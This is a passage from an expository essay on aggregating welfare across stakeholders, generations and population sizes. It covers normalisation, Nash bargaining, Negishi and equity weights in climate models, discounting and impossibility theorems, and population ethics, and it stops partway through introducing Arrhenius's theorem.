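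The result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument leads to range normalisation, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously right. A second argument concerns how much a tiny increase in a party's weight would improve the decision by that party's own standards. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement equal for every party. Because both arguments lead to variance normalisation, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best method of its kind.

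They would not apply it as the table does, though. They reject calculating the spread from only the options being considered, partly because this can lead to cycles. With only two options, either method gives every stakeholder's preferred option the same lead over the other, however strong the preference, so the result is a majority vote, as in Condorcet's cycle. The other problem is that some decisions matter more to one person than to another. In a group choosing between two lunches, a guest with a fatal allergy would have no more say than one who slightly prefers soup.

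Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose calculating each person's spread over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how probable each was before any evidence came in. Removing R from one menu would then make no difference. But a planner would have to know where P and Q lie among everything that could ever happen to each stakeholder, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a score. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this is hard, but say they are describing what makes a choice correct, not necessarily a practical procedure.

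Equal say also differs from equal concern for welfare. Like the Borda count, normalisation ignores how much more one person may care than another. This may be fair when people have agreed to share power, but it is a poor way to find out who would suffer more. The dispute over which normalisation to use is of the kind described in claim 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* supports claim 4. It reports that no method of this sort can respect Pareto dominance, avoid dictatorship and be independent of irrelevant alternatives all at once, and that none is immune to lying.

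### Bargaining instead of weights

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that needs no explicit weights. It uses a *disagreement point*, the list of what each party gets if the talks fail. If party i gets xᵢ from an outcome and dᵢ if the talks fail, the Nash solution for two parties is the outcome with the largest product of gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), among those where neither party gets less than dᵢ.

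This is the Nash product with each scale's zero moved to the disagreement point. The choice still doesn't depend on the unit of a party's scale, and it no longer depends on the scale's starting point, because a constant added to all of a party's numbers cancels out. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls this a *collective* normalisation, unlike range and variance, which set each person's scale from that person's utilities alone.

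Suppose two parties can divide 10 units of utility however they like. If both get nothing when talks fail, the solution is (5, 5). If the first party would still get 4, the solution is (7, 3), because each then gains 3 and no other division gives a larger product of gains. If the first party would get nothing but can threaten to make the second lose 4 when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, −4) and the solution is again (7, 3). In both cases, the party with less to lose from failure gets more, which in climate negotiations would usually be the country that can afford sea walls and air conditioning.

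Need can also weaken a party's position when the disagreement point is the same for both. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first person's utility rises in proportion to the money, while the second person's rises with its square root, so the second person values the first few dollars more than later ones. The Nash solution gives the second person about $33. A poor person who badly needs a little money may likewise get less because they are readier to settle.

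If the available outcomes form a convex set, Nash's solution, like any undominated choice, implies a set of weights. Each party's weight is one divided by its gain over the disagreement point. The method produces these weights as an output, which is useful for finding an agreement that parties with the power to leave would accept. It is much weaker as an account of fairness, since the disagreement point may reflect conquest, luck or an earlier injustice. It also offers little to people not yet born, who will bear many of the consequences but can't threaten to leave.

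### Negishi weights in climate models

Economists study the long-run effects of climate change using *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of the economy with one of the climate. Many of these models calculate how fast to cut emissions by maximising a weighted sum of welfare over regions and dates. The weights on dates, which involve discounting, are a separate problem. For regions, a common choice is *Negishi weights*, named after Takashi Negishi. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) lists four well-known models that use them, including William Nordhaus and Zili Yang's RICE.

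A region's Negishi weight is one divided by its *marginal utility*, the welfare that one more dollar of consumption would add there. If utility is the logarithm of income, one more dollar adds 1/50,000 to the utility of a rich person with an income of $50,000 and 1/2,000 to that of a poor person with $2,000. Their Negishi weights are 50,000 and 2,000, or 25 to 1 in favour of the rich person. After weighting, a dollar adds 1 to the total whoever gets it, so moving money from one to the other produces no gain in the model.

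The *elasticity* of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly marginal utility falls as income rises. With logarithmic utility, η is 1. At η = 2, a person with 25 times another's income gains 1/625 as much utility from an extra dollar.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi weight on the rich person's welfare, relative to the poor person's | 25 | 625 |
| Value of a dollar to the poor person, relative to the rich person, with Negishi weights | 1 | 1 |
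| The same with equal weights | 25 | 625 |

Negishi had a different purpose. He proved that the outcome of a competitive market also maximises a weighted sum of utilities if the weights are set in this way, which gave economists a convenient way to calculate market outcomes. They guess the weights, check whether everyone can afford what the result assigns them, adjust the weights and repeat. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how climate modellers first run the model without trade or transfers between regions. They then calculate each region's marginal utility in each period, turn these into weights, and run the model again.

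Stanton's main criticism is that the models apply diminishing returns selectively. They assume that people in the future will be richer, so a dollar is worth less to them than to us, which is one reason to spend less on preventing future damage. By the same reasoning, a dollar should be worth more in a poor country than in a rich one today, but the Negishi weights cancel out this difference, which would otherwise require rich countries to give something up. She also objects that modellers describe the weights in technical phrases such as equalising the shadow price of capital, so most people who use the results don't realise that the welfare of the rich counts for more.

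The modellers reply, reasonably, that with equal weights and no limit on transfers, the model's first recommendation would be to equalise incomes across the world. One group, which Stanton quotes, wrote that climate change would then be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Nordhaus, whom Lang quotes, says that if the existing distribution of wealth is unjust, the maximisation is only an algorithm with no compelling ethical force. On this view the model simulates a market with an efficient carbon price, and nobody should read it as advice to a world government.

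This defence works for a simulation, but it fails once somebody presents the resulting carbon price as the best one. The point about transfers does not justify the weights either. If governments will not make large transfers, a modeller can keep the weights equal and add a constraint that rules out such transfers, as Lang does. This separates the ethical judgement in the weights from the political assumption in the constraint.

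Lang ran RICE with equal weights and with Negishi weights. With a single global carbon price, equal weights raise the 2025 price by about 15%. If prices can differ between regions, equal weights raise them in rich countries and lower them in poor ones, and total emissions are 21% lower. Most of the increase in the single price comes from Africa, which has the highest damage per tonne and the fastest population growth in the model. The best carbon price for Africa is more than twice the best one for the United States.

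The change is only 15%, although the weights differ by a factor of 25 or more, because equal weights raise the value of what poor countries spend on cutting emissions as well as the value of the damage they avoid. Lang proves that the single price could even fall. It rises only if poorer countries would prefer a higher price than richer ones, which depends on the actual damage and costs.

### Equity weights and the social cost of carbon

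The effect is much larger in estimates of the social cost of carbon, which count only damage. Governments use these estimates to judge regulations, since preventing a tonne of emissions is worthwhile if it costs less than the damage that tonne would cause. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the social cost at $190 a tonne, counting a dollar of damage in Chad the same as a dollar in Texas.

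Prest and colleagues recalculated it with *equity weights*, which count a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person. They used GIVE, one of the three models behind the agency's estimate, and multiplied the damage in each country by (y/y₀)^(−η), where y is the country's income per person and y₀ is the median US income. They set η at 1.4, the value the US government suggested in its guidelines. A country with a third of the US income then gets a weight of nearly 5. By the same formula, a dollar to the person on $2,000 counts about 91 times as much as a dollar to the person on $50,000.

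Changing only these weights, with the discounting kept the same, raised the social cost of carbon by a factor of nearly 8. With η between 1 and 1.5 the factor was roughly 4 to 10, and at η = 2 it was more than 25. The weighted estimate was over $1,300 a tonne when future welfare counted almost as much as present welfare, and about $400 with a higher discount rate. These figures leave out inequality within countries, and including it would probably raise them further.

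The increase is so large because the median American is richer than about 90% of the world's population, so nearly everyone abroad gets a weight above 1. With a poorer reference person, every weight would be smaller, and the weighted estimate could fall below the unweighted one. Prest and colleagues compare choosing the reference person to choosing units. The choice doesn't affect whether a policy's benefits exceed its costs, as long as analysts weight both in the same way. The $1,300 can therefore be compared directly with costs that fall on typical Americans, whose weight is about 1. It shouldn't be compared with the unweighted costs of a policy paid for by farmers living on $2,000 a year, because each dollar they pay should also be weighted by 91.

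Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* that weights may change the sign of an estimate as well as its size. This can happen when a model predicts that some warming benefits rich, cold countries by more money than it costs poor, hot ones. The unweighted sum is then a net benefit, while the weighted sum can be a net loss.

Despite this, equity weights have become rarer in research. *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy* (Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) examined 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon and found equity weights in fewer than 5% of the papers from 2020 to 2025. It notes that the same studies routinely use diminishing marginal utility to justify discounting, the inconsistency Stanton pointed out in Negishi-weighted models. Leaving out equity weights is also an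 ethical choice, because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, as Negishi weights do.

Governments have differed in their use of distributional weights. When Prest and colleagues wrote in August 2024, Britain allowed them in cost-benefit analysis, and Germany used them for its official social cost of carbon. The US government had never used them. The November 2023 version of its guidelines, Circular A-4, allowed agencies to use weights if they applied them to all costs and benefits, but gave little help in deciding whether to do so. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke that version and reinstate the one from 2003.

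### Weights in the boardroom

Company directors face similar choices if they accept *stakeholder theory*, the view that they should run a company to benefit everyone it affects, including employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. In *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics*, Miller (2025) argues that the theory's supporters have spent ninety years telling directors to balance these interests without explaining what that means. In his example, a company has 100 stakeholders. One plan benefits 20 and harms 10, while another benefits 40 and harms 30. Winners outnumber losers by 10 in both plans, so subtracting losers from winners doesn't show which is better, and the gains and losses may also differ in size.

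The traditional *shareholder theory* avoids the problem because the law presumes that all shareholders want the same thing, a higher share value. Under Delaware law, directors may treat workers or customers generously only if this also benefits shareholders in the long run. This approach also chooses weights, since it gives everyone else zero weight beyond what the law and their contracts guarantee. The problem returns when directors consider what else shareholders care about. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales propose that companies maximise shareholders' welfare instead of share value, and Miller points out that shareholders will then disagree just as other stakeholders do.

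Suppose closing a factory would give 10,000 shareholders $1,000 each and cost 100 workers $60,000 each. The board could set the weights in several ways.

| Method | For closing | Against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, or range normalisation | 10,000 | 100 | Close |
| Sum of money | $10 million | $6 million | Close |
| Equity weights, with a worker's dollar counting three times | $10 million | $18 million | Keep open |
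| Nash bargaining, if the workers can block the closure | – | – | Close, and pay the workers $8 million |

Logarithmic utility would give a weight of three if a typical shareholder's income were three times a typical worker's. In the last row, the two groups bargain, and each values money in proportion to its amount. Closing the factory creates a surplus of $4 million, which they split equally after the workers have recovered their loss. If the workers cannot block the closure, the same method gives them nothing.

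Miller is right that the instruction to balance everyone's interests doesn't determine which row to follow, but he goes too far in claiming that such phrases have no clear meaning until directors adopt the methods of welfare economics. A board can settle many questions with rough comparisons of the kind Sen proposed. In this example, equity weights favour closure only if a worker's dollar counts for less than 1.67 times a shareholder's, and in many companies the directors could say with some confidence whether it does.

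The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Grégory Ponthière, whose work Miller cites, argue that directors could go most of the way towards maximising the total surplus of a company's customers and suppliers by following simple management rules not very different from maximising profit. Surplus here is an amount of money, such as the difference between what a customer would have paid and the actual price. Adding up surpluses without further weights therefore treats a dollar as equally important whoever receives it, as Negishi weights do.

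## Adding up welfare over time

Weights on countries or shareholders don't settle how much the welfare of people in 2200 should count compared with the welfare of people today. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, studied that question in 1928 to work out how much a nation should save. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, he applied the utilitarian calculus to paths of welfare over time. Each generation is a stakeholder, and each option is a *stream* (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where x₁ is the welfare of the generation alive now, x₂ is that of the next, and so on without end. In the standard model, each generation lives for one period, all generations are the same size, and welfare lies within fixed limits such as 0 and 1.

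A plain sum can't rank these streams. For example, (1, 1, 1, …) and (½, ½, ½, …) both add up to infinity, although every generation is twice as well off in the first. The usual remedy is to multiply welfare by a *discount factor* α, a number between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay. The score is x₁ + αx₂ + α²x₃ + …, which is always finite. With α = 0.9, the two streams score 10 and 5. Ramsey thought discounting was indefensible and wrote that it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

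### The case for a discount factor

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the discounted sum a foundation in a series of papers from 1960 onwards. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out his theorem, which places five conditions on a complete ranking of streams:

- *Continuity*: if one stream is better than another, it stays better after any change that is small enough in every period.
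- *Sensitivity*: the first generation's welfare makes a difference to at least one comparison.
- *Independence*: the ranking of two streams that differ only in the first period, only in the first two, or only after the first does not depend on the welfare levels they share.
- *Stationarity*: if two streams give the first generation the same welfare, removing that generation and moving everyone else forward a period leaves the ranking unchanged.
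- *Monotonicity*: a stream that is at least as good for every generation is at least as good overall.

Any ranking that meets all five conditions has a scalar measure, which is a discounted sum of welfare levels, possibly after each level is transformed by a function that never decreases. Koopmans conceded that independence is unrealistic but defended it as a way to make the problem manageable. He also had an ethical preference for treating generations alike, but gave it up because it conflicted with the other conditions.

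The theorem does not determine α, so claim 1 remains. Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over long periods. Suppose a dollar adds the same welfare no matter when somebody receives it. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, a one-dollar investment is worthwhile if it returns at least $4 after 100 years or $16 after 200. At 2.7%, it has to return at least $14 after 100 years or $206 after 200.

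Lauwers also gives an example in which discounting favours destroying a forest. If every generation cuts at a sustainable rate, each gets a welfare of 0.25 for ever. Under a second plan, the first n generations cut less and get 0.1 each, the next n cut as much as they can and get 1 each, and everyone after that gets nothing. With the discount weights scaled to add up to 1, the sustainable plan scores 0.25, while the second can score about 0.30. At a discount rate of 1.4% per period, the second plan scores highest when n is 57.

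### Diamond's theorem and Basu and Mitra's

The discounted sum treats generations unequally, since it values (1, 0, 0, …) at 1 and (0, 1, 0, …) at only α. *Finite anonymity*, which is anonymity for any finite number of swaps between generations, rules out this unequal treatment.

Anonymity can't cover every rearrangement of an infinite stream, because some conflict with Pareto dominance. In the stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …), we can move generation 2's welfare to generation 1, generation 4's to generation 2, and so on, and move each odd-numbered generation's 0 two places later. The result is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which dominates the original although it contains the same welfare levels. *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Lauwers, 2009) shows that a rearrangement is compatible with Pareto dominance exactly when repeating it eventually returns each generation's welfare to its starting place. Every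 finite rearrangement meets this condition.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, asked whether an evaluator has to favour earlier generations. His best-known result, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete ranking can combine continuity, respect for Pareto dominance and finite anonymity. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no scalar measure, even a discontinuous one, can meet the last two conditions. Giving up continuity, a technical condition that leximin also violates, therefore does not make a scalar measure possible. Diamond's theorem follows from Basu and Mitra's, because any continuous complete ranking that respects dominance has a scalar measure.

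The proof needs only streams of zeros and ones. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼, ¾, ⅕, ⅖, and assign the first fraction to generation 1, the second to generation 2, and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, construct two streams. The *lower* stream gives a generation 1 if its fraction is less than r, and 0 otherwise. The *upper* stream is the same, except that the first generation with a 0 gets a 1 instead.

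| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | ½ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ¼ | ¾ | ⅕ | ⅖ |
| Lower stream for r = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper stream for r = 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with generations 1 and 2 swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower stream for r = 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The upper stream for 0.3 dominates the lower one, so it must have a higher score, and the two scores are the endpoints of an interval on the number line. The upper stream for 0.3 must also score less than the lower stream for 0.45. Neither of these two streams dominates the other, because generation 1 does better in the stream for 0.3 and generation 2 does better in the stream for 0.45. But by anonymity, swapping those two generations in the upper stream for 0.3 doesn't change its score, and the lower stream for 0.45 dominates the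 swapped stream.

The same method works for any two numbers r < s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, and their generations get 1 in the lower stream for s. At most one of them gets 1 in the upper stream for r. If the extra 1 in that stream went to a generation that has 0 in the lower stream for s, we can swap it with the 0 of a generation whose fraction lies between r and s. The interval for r therefore lies entirely below the interval for s, so no two intervals overlap. As in Debreu's proof for the lexicographic ranking, the number line can't hold uncountably many separate intervals, so the scores can't exist.

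The lexicographic ranking is a weak example of claim 2 because few people would give one interest absolute priority over another. Basu and Mitra's theorem is the clearest example because it covers every ranking that respects dominance and treats generations alike, and many people find it hard to give up either condition.

Weakening the Pareto condition slightly doesn't help. One weaker version, based on the idea that a single generation is negligible among infinitely many, requires the score to rise only when infinitely many generations gain. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, prove that no scalar measure satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity. Alcantud (2013), in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, finds a similar conflict without using anonymity. He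 requires only that the score never falls when no generation loses, and that it rises when a better-off generation gives something up and a worse-off one gains more than that, without overtaking it. For nearly any range of welfare levels, no scalar measure meets both requirements.

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Claim 2 also requires that a complete ranking exists, which Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980. He began with a partial ranking, which places one stream above another if some finite rearrangement of the first dominates the second. He then used Szpilrajn's theorem to extend this to a complete ranking that keeps every comparison in the partial one, so it still respects dominance and finite anonymity.

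The extension settles almost all of the comparisons. With ten generations and welfare levels picked at random between 0 and 1, dominance alone ranks one pair of streams in 512, by a formula that Lauwers gives, while dominance and anonymity together rank 18% of pairs. With infinitely many generations, both shares are zero. Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that the remaining comparisons can be made consistently, but it gives no rule for making them. Its proof uses the *axiom of choice*, the assumption that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets at once, even without a rule for picking.

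Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that no other method can avoid this assumption. His argument is simplest for streams of zeros and ones. Suppose separate fair coin tosses determine each generation's value in two streams. By anonymity, rearranging finitely many generations in either stream doesn't change how the streams rank. A theorem about random sequences then implies that the probability of the first stream ranking above the second is either 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second has the same probability of ranking above the first. Both probabilities can't be 1, so both are 0 and the streams almost certainly tie.

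It follows that some stream z ties with almost every other stream. If we reverse the first generation's coin in a random stream, the new stream is just as random, so both almost certainly tie with z and therefore with each other. This is a contradiction, because one of them dominates the other. The question about probability therefore has no answer. In mathematical terms, the set of pairs in which the first stream ranks higher is *non-measurable*.

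Robert Solovay had shown in 1970 that without the full axiom of choice, mathematicians cannot prove that non-measurable sets of real numbers exist, even if they keep a weaker version of the axiom that is enough for nearly all of economics. They therefore cannot prove that the rankings in Svensson's theorem exist without the full axiom either. Zame also showed that nobody can write down a formula for a ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it has both properties. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route and compared the ranking to a treasure that exists but whose location nobody will ever reveal.

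Zame also claimed, wrongly, that almost all pairs of streams tie in any such ranking. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen change Svensson's construction slightly and obtain a ranking in which almost no pairs tie. The results described above still hold, because Zame's proofs of them use the faulty step only where he has assumed that the sets are measurable, and the step is valid there.

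An evaluator who wants to respect dominance and treat generations alike therefore can't state a complete ranking, let alone a score, and so has none to defend in an argument about a particular policy. This doesn't prove claim 3, since another evaluator may have good reasons to treat generations unequally.

### Rankings that leave gaps

One option is to accept a partial ranking. Under the *overtaking criterion*, introduced by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, one stream is better than another if its running total is higher from some date onwards. This criterion satisfies Pareto dominance. It also satisfies finite anonymity, because swapping welfare levels between finitely many dates leaves the running total unchanged from the last of those dates onwards. Crespo and colleagues point out that no scalar measure can both agree with every overtaking comparison and satisfy finite anonymity.

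A second criterion ranks one stream above another if its average lead per generation eventually stays above some positive amount. The table compares both criteria with a discounted sum.

| First stream | Second stream | Overtaking | Long-run average | Discounted sum, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | (½, ½, ½, ½, …) | First | First | First |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, …) | (0, 0, 0, 0, …) | First | Unranked | First |
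| (0, 1, 1, 1, …) | (1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, …) | First | First | Second |
| (½, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) | Unranked | Unranked | First |

In the last row, the first stream is ahead by ½ after every odd-numbered generation and behind by ½ after every even-numbered one, so neither takes a permanent lead. A planner who can't compare the two may still be able to rule out many worse options. The History of Economic Thought Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* explains that a path is optimal under this criterion if no other path beats it, even if it doesn't beat all the others.

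Overtaking also retains a slight bias towards the present. The streams (1, 0, 0, …) and (½, ¼, ⅛, …) both add up to 1, but overtaking ranks the first higher because its running total is ahead at every date. Lauwers notes that an evaluator can avoid this by first checking whether the difference between the running totals converges. Another criterion, the *patient limit*, ranks one stream above another if its discounted sum is higher for every discount factor close enough to 1. Zame lists it among the criteria that treat generations equally, but it ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …), because α is greater than α² for every discount factor α below 1.

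The third row of the table illustrates an objection that Arrow raised in 1999. The first generation gives up everything so that each later generation can gain 0.1. Overtaking counts this as an improvement because the total gain exceeds the loss after 11 generations, and it would still do so if each gain were only a millionth. Arrow concluded that treating all generations alike conflicts with the intuition that no generation should have to save an excessive share of what it has. Koopmans expressed a similar view in his Nobel lecture, calling it "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin" to deny distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption.

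The objection that one generation bears too much of the burden is a reason to limit sacrifices, but discounting is a crude way to do it. A formula that gives priority to the worse off addresses the objection directly. It protects the present generation if later ones will be richer, and later generations if they will be poorer, as in the forest example. A discount factor gives later generations' welfare less weight even when they will be poorer.

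An evaluator can also keep a scalar measure and weaken the Pareto condition. In *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably*, Basu and Mitra report several ways to obtain a real-valued measure by relaxing that condition or restricting the welfare levels. For example, if welfare levels are whole numbers from 0 upwards, the lowest level in the stream is a scalar measure that satisfies finite anonymity and rises whenever every generation is better off. If welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, however, this measure can stay the same when every generation is better off, because it assigns 0 to both (0, 0, 0, …) and (½, ⅓, ¼, …), whose levels approach 0.

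Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a criterion that keeps dominance but gives up anonymity. It is a weighted average of a discounted sum and a term that depends only on the stream's long-run behaviour, so neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the ranking. In the forest example, the long-run term is 0.25 for the sustainable plan and 0 for the other, so the sustainable plan ranks higher if that term's weight exceeds about 17%.

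### A future that may end

Assuming that the future is finite isn't enough to avoid these theorems, because nobody knows which generation will be last. If everyone knew that it would be generation 1,000, a plain sum would respect dominance and treat all generations alike. In the discussion of Ben_West (2015), *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, one reader objected that life will probably end after a finite time. The reply was that life may well end after some date, but a formula that stops counting there makes it irrelevant whether life ends.

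Uncertainty about the end leads to a better formula. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that humanity dies out, the chance of surviving for t years is 0.999ᵗ. The expected total of welfare is therefore the sum of each year's welfare multiplied by 0.999ᵗ. This is a discounted sum, but it has a different justification, because everyone who lives counts equally and later people count for less only because they may never live. (It also gives a score of zero to people who never live, which is a judgement about populations of different sizes.)

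The *Stern Review* (2006), a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year for this reason. At that rate, welfare a century from now has about 90% of the weight of welfare today, and welfare in a thousand years has 37%. The review discounted future money at a higher rate, to allow for rising incomes.

Extinction risk can justify only low discount rates on welfare. A planner who discounts welfare by 1.4% a year solely because of this risk is assuming a 75% chance that humanity dies out within a century. At 2.7%, the chance is 93%. Someone who considers these figures far too high needs another argument for the rest of the rate, and has to explain why a person's welfare matters less because that person is born later.

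A fixed rate is also unsuitable for decisions that change the risk. If welfare is the same every year, a constant annual risk of 0.1% gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and reducing the risk to 0.05% doubles it. The planner would miss this benefit by scoring both options with the same factor of 0.999, so the survival probabilities should depend on the option.

Finally, the expected total is finite only if the risk of extinction stays high enough. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that. The chance that humanity survives forever is then about 81%, so the weights on later centuries never fall below that level. A constant level of welfare therefore adds up to infinity, and the evaluator again faces the kind of streams covered by Diamond's theorem.

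### Stakeholders who discount at different rates

The cases so far have involved generations and a single planner who uses one discount factor or none. A different problem arises when the stakeholders are alive at the same time and discount the future at different rates. Suppose a project can give each of two people 10 units now or 12 units one period later. One person has a discount factor of 0.9 per period and the other has a discount factor of 0.5. A planner adds up their discounted welfare, giving both people equal weight.

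Taking 10 units now scores 10. Waiting for 12 scores 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 for the patient person and 12 × 0.5 = 6 for the impatient one, an average of 8.4, so the planner takes the 10. Next, suppose the choice is between 10 units in period 10 and 12 in period 11.

| Value today | Patient person (0.9) | Impatient person (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units in period 10 | 3.487 | 0.010 | 1.748 |
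| 12 units in period 11 | 3.766 | 0.006 | 1.886 |

The planner now intends to wait. But when period 10 arrives, the options are again "10 now" and "12 one period later", so a planner who still weights both people equally will take the 10. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The planner switches even though the patient person always prefers to wait and the impatient person never does. When the plan is made, the impatient person has little influence on it because they place almost no value on anything ten periods away. Once the choice is immediate, that person would lose 4 units by waiting, while the patient person would gain only 0.8.

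The conflict is general. Stéphane Zuber, in *The aggregation of preferences: can we ignore the past?* (2011), proved that a social ranking that respects the Pareto condition can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), proved that when people discount at different rates, every non-dictatorial method of combining their utilities that respects the Pareto condition is time-inconsistent. Both results support claim 4. A planner who keeps the Pareto condition has three options.

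The first is to adopt one person's discount factor. At 0.9 the planner always waits and at 0.5 always takes the 10, so the inconsistency disappears, but the other person's attitude to time no longer counts. Averaging the two factors to get 0.7 violates the Pareto condition, even though it looks fairer. For example, suppose a project gives each person 48 units now, takes 140 from each next period, and gives each 100 the period after. At 0.9 the project is worth 48 − 126 + 81 = 3, and at 0.5 it is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, so both people want it. At 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the planner rejects it.

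Alternatively, the planner can keep the equal weights and accept the inconsistency. A planner who foresees the reversal might sign a contract or pass a law that penalises taking the 10 in period 10. But this favours today's judgement over the one made in period 10, although both are based on equal weights. If no such commitment is possible, it is better to predict what the group will do and plan for that than to rely on a decision to wait that it won't keep.

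The third possibility is to let the weights depend on the date. The original plan remains optimal if each person's weight shrinks by their own discount factor every period. In period 10 the ratio of the weights is then 0.9¹⁰ to 0.5¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. Waiting scores 10.8 with these weights, so the planner keeps to the plan. This resembles Critch's rule for people with different beliefs, except that weight shifts towards the more patient person whatever happens, rather than towards the better forecaster.

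Two people who expect to live through the whole plan might agree to this at the start, because the impatient one cares little about distant periods and can trade influence over them for more early benefits. The case is weaker for a country, because many people alive in period 10 took no part in the agreement. An impatient person born after the plan began would have 1/357 of the influence of a patient one, and the early benefits given in exchange would have gone to somebody else.

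## Comparing futures with different numbers of people

A long-run plan affects which people will exist as well as how they fare. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had met a month later, the parents would have had a different child. A carbon tax or a new railway changes when and where millions of couples meet, and after a few generations almost everyone will be a different person from those who would otherwise have existed. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* points out that climate policies lead to futures that differ in how many people live, how well they live and who they are.

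An evaluator who accepts anonymity can still rank (5, 5) above (4, 4) when the two futures contain different people. Comparing futures with different numbers of people is harder because their outcome vectors have different lengths. *Population axiology* is the study of how to rank such futures.

### Total, average and critical level

The three best-known measures need a welfare scale on which a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The *total* adds up everyone's welfare. The *average* divides the total by the number of people. A *critical-level* measure subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra life at level c leaves the score unchanged.

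| Population | Total | Average | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 950 |
| 2,000 people at 1 | 2,000 | 1 | −8,000 |
| 10 people at 100 and 5 at −10 | 950 | 63.3 | 875 |
| 10 people at 100 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 12.7 | 850 |

The total is higher for the 2,000 people, while the average and the critical-level score are higher for the ten. In the last two rows, each of the five people at −10 lowers the critical-level score by 15, for a total of 75, and each of the hundred people at 4 lowers it by 1, for a total of 100. The measure therefore ranks adding five miserable lives above adding a hundred lives that are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the *Sadistic Conclusion*. Any critical level above zero has this consequence, because enough lives just above zero will lower the score by more than one bad life does.

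The average has the same problem in the table, and others. If ten people have a welfare of −100, adding ten more at −50 raises the average to −75, although all twenty are suffering. Whether one more child raises the average also depends on how well everyone else in history has lived, so a couple would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived to work out whether their child makes the world better by this measure.

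### Parfit's mere-addition argument

The total avoids these problems, but a large enough population at welfare 1 always has a higher total than a small one at 100. Derek Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) quotes his original wording, in which, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

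Rejecting the total does not dispose of the problem, because Parfit's mere-addition argument of 1984 reaches the same conclusion from comparisons that look harmless one at a time. Here it is with small numbers:

| | Who exists | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100 and 1,990 at 0.4 | 1,796 | 0.9 |
| Z | 2,000 people at 1 | 2,000 | 1 |

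A+ is A plus extra people whose lives are worth living and whose existence harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A. Z has as many people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and no inequality, so Z seems better than A+. If A+ is at least as good as A, and Z is better than A+, then Z is better than A.

The claim that A+ is "no worse" than A is slightly too weak for this argument. It holds even if A and A+ are unranked, and in that case Z need not be better than A. A defender of the average or of a critical level can also deny this first step. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, notes that the early paradoxes all relied on some version of the step, which he calls controversial, and he set out to do without it.

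### A theorem without mere addition

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, shows that any ranking based on welfare alone that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three unattractive consequences. If we turn each consequence into a condition that forbids it, there are six conditions, and no transitive ranking meets all of them:

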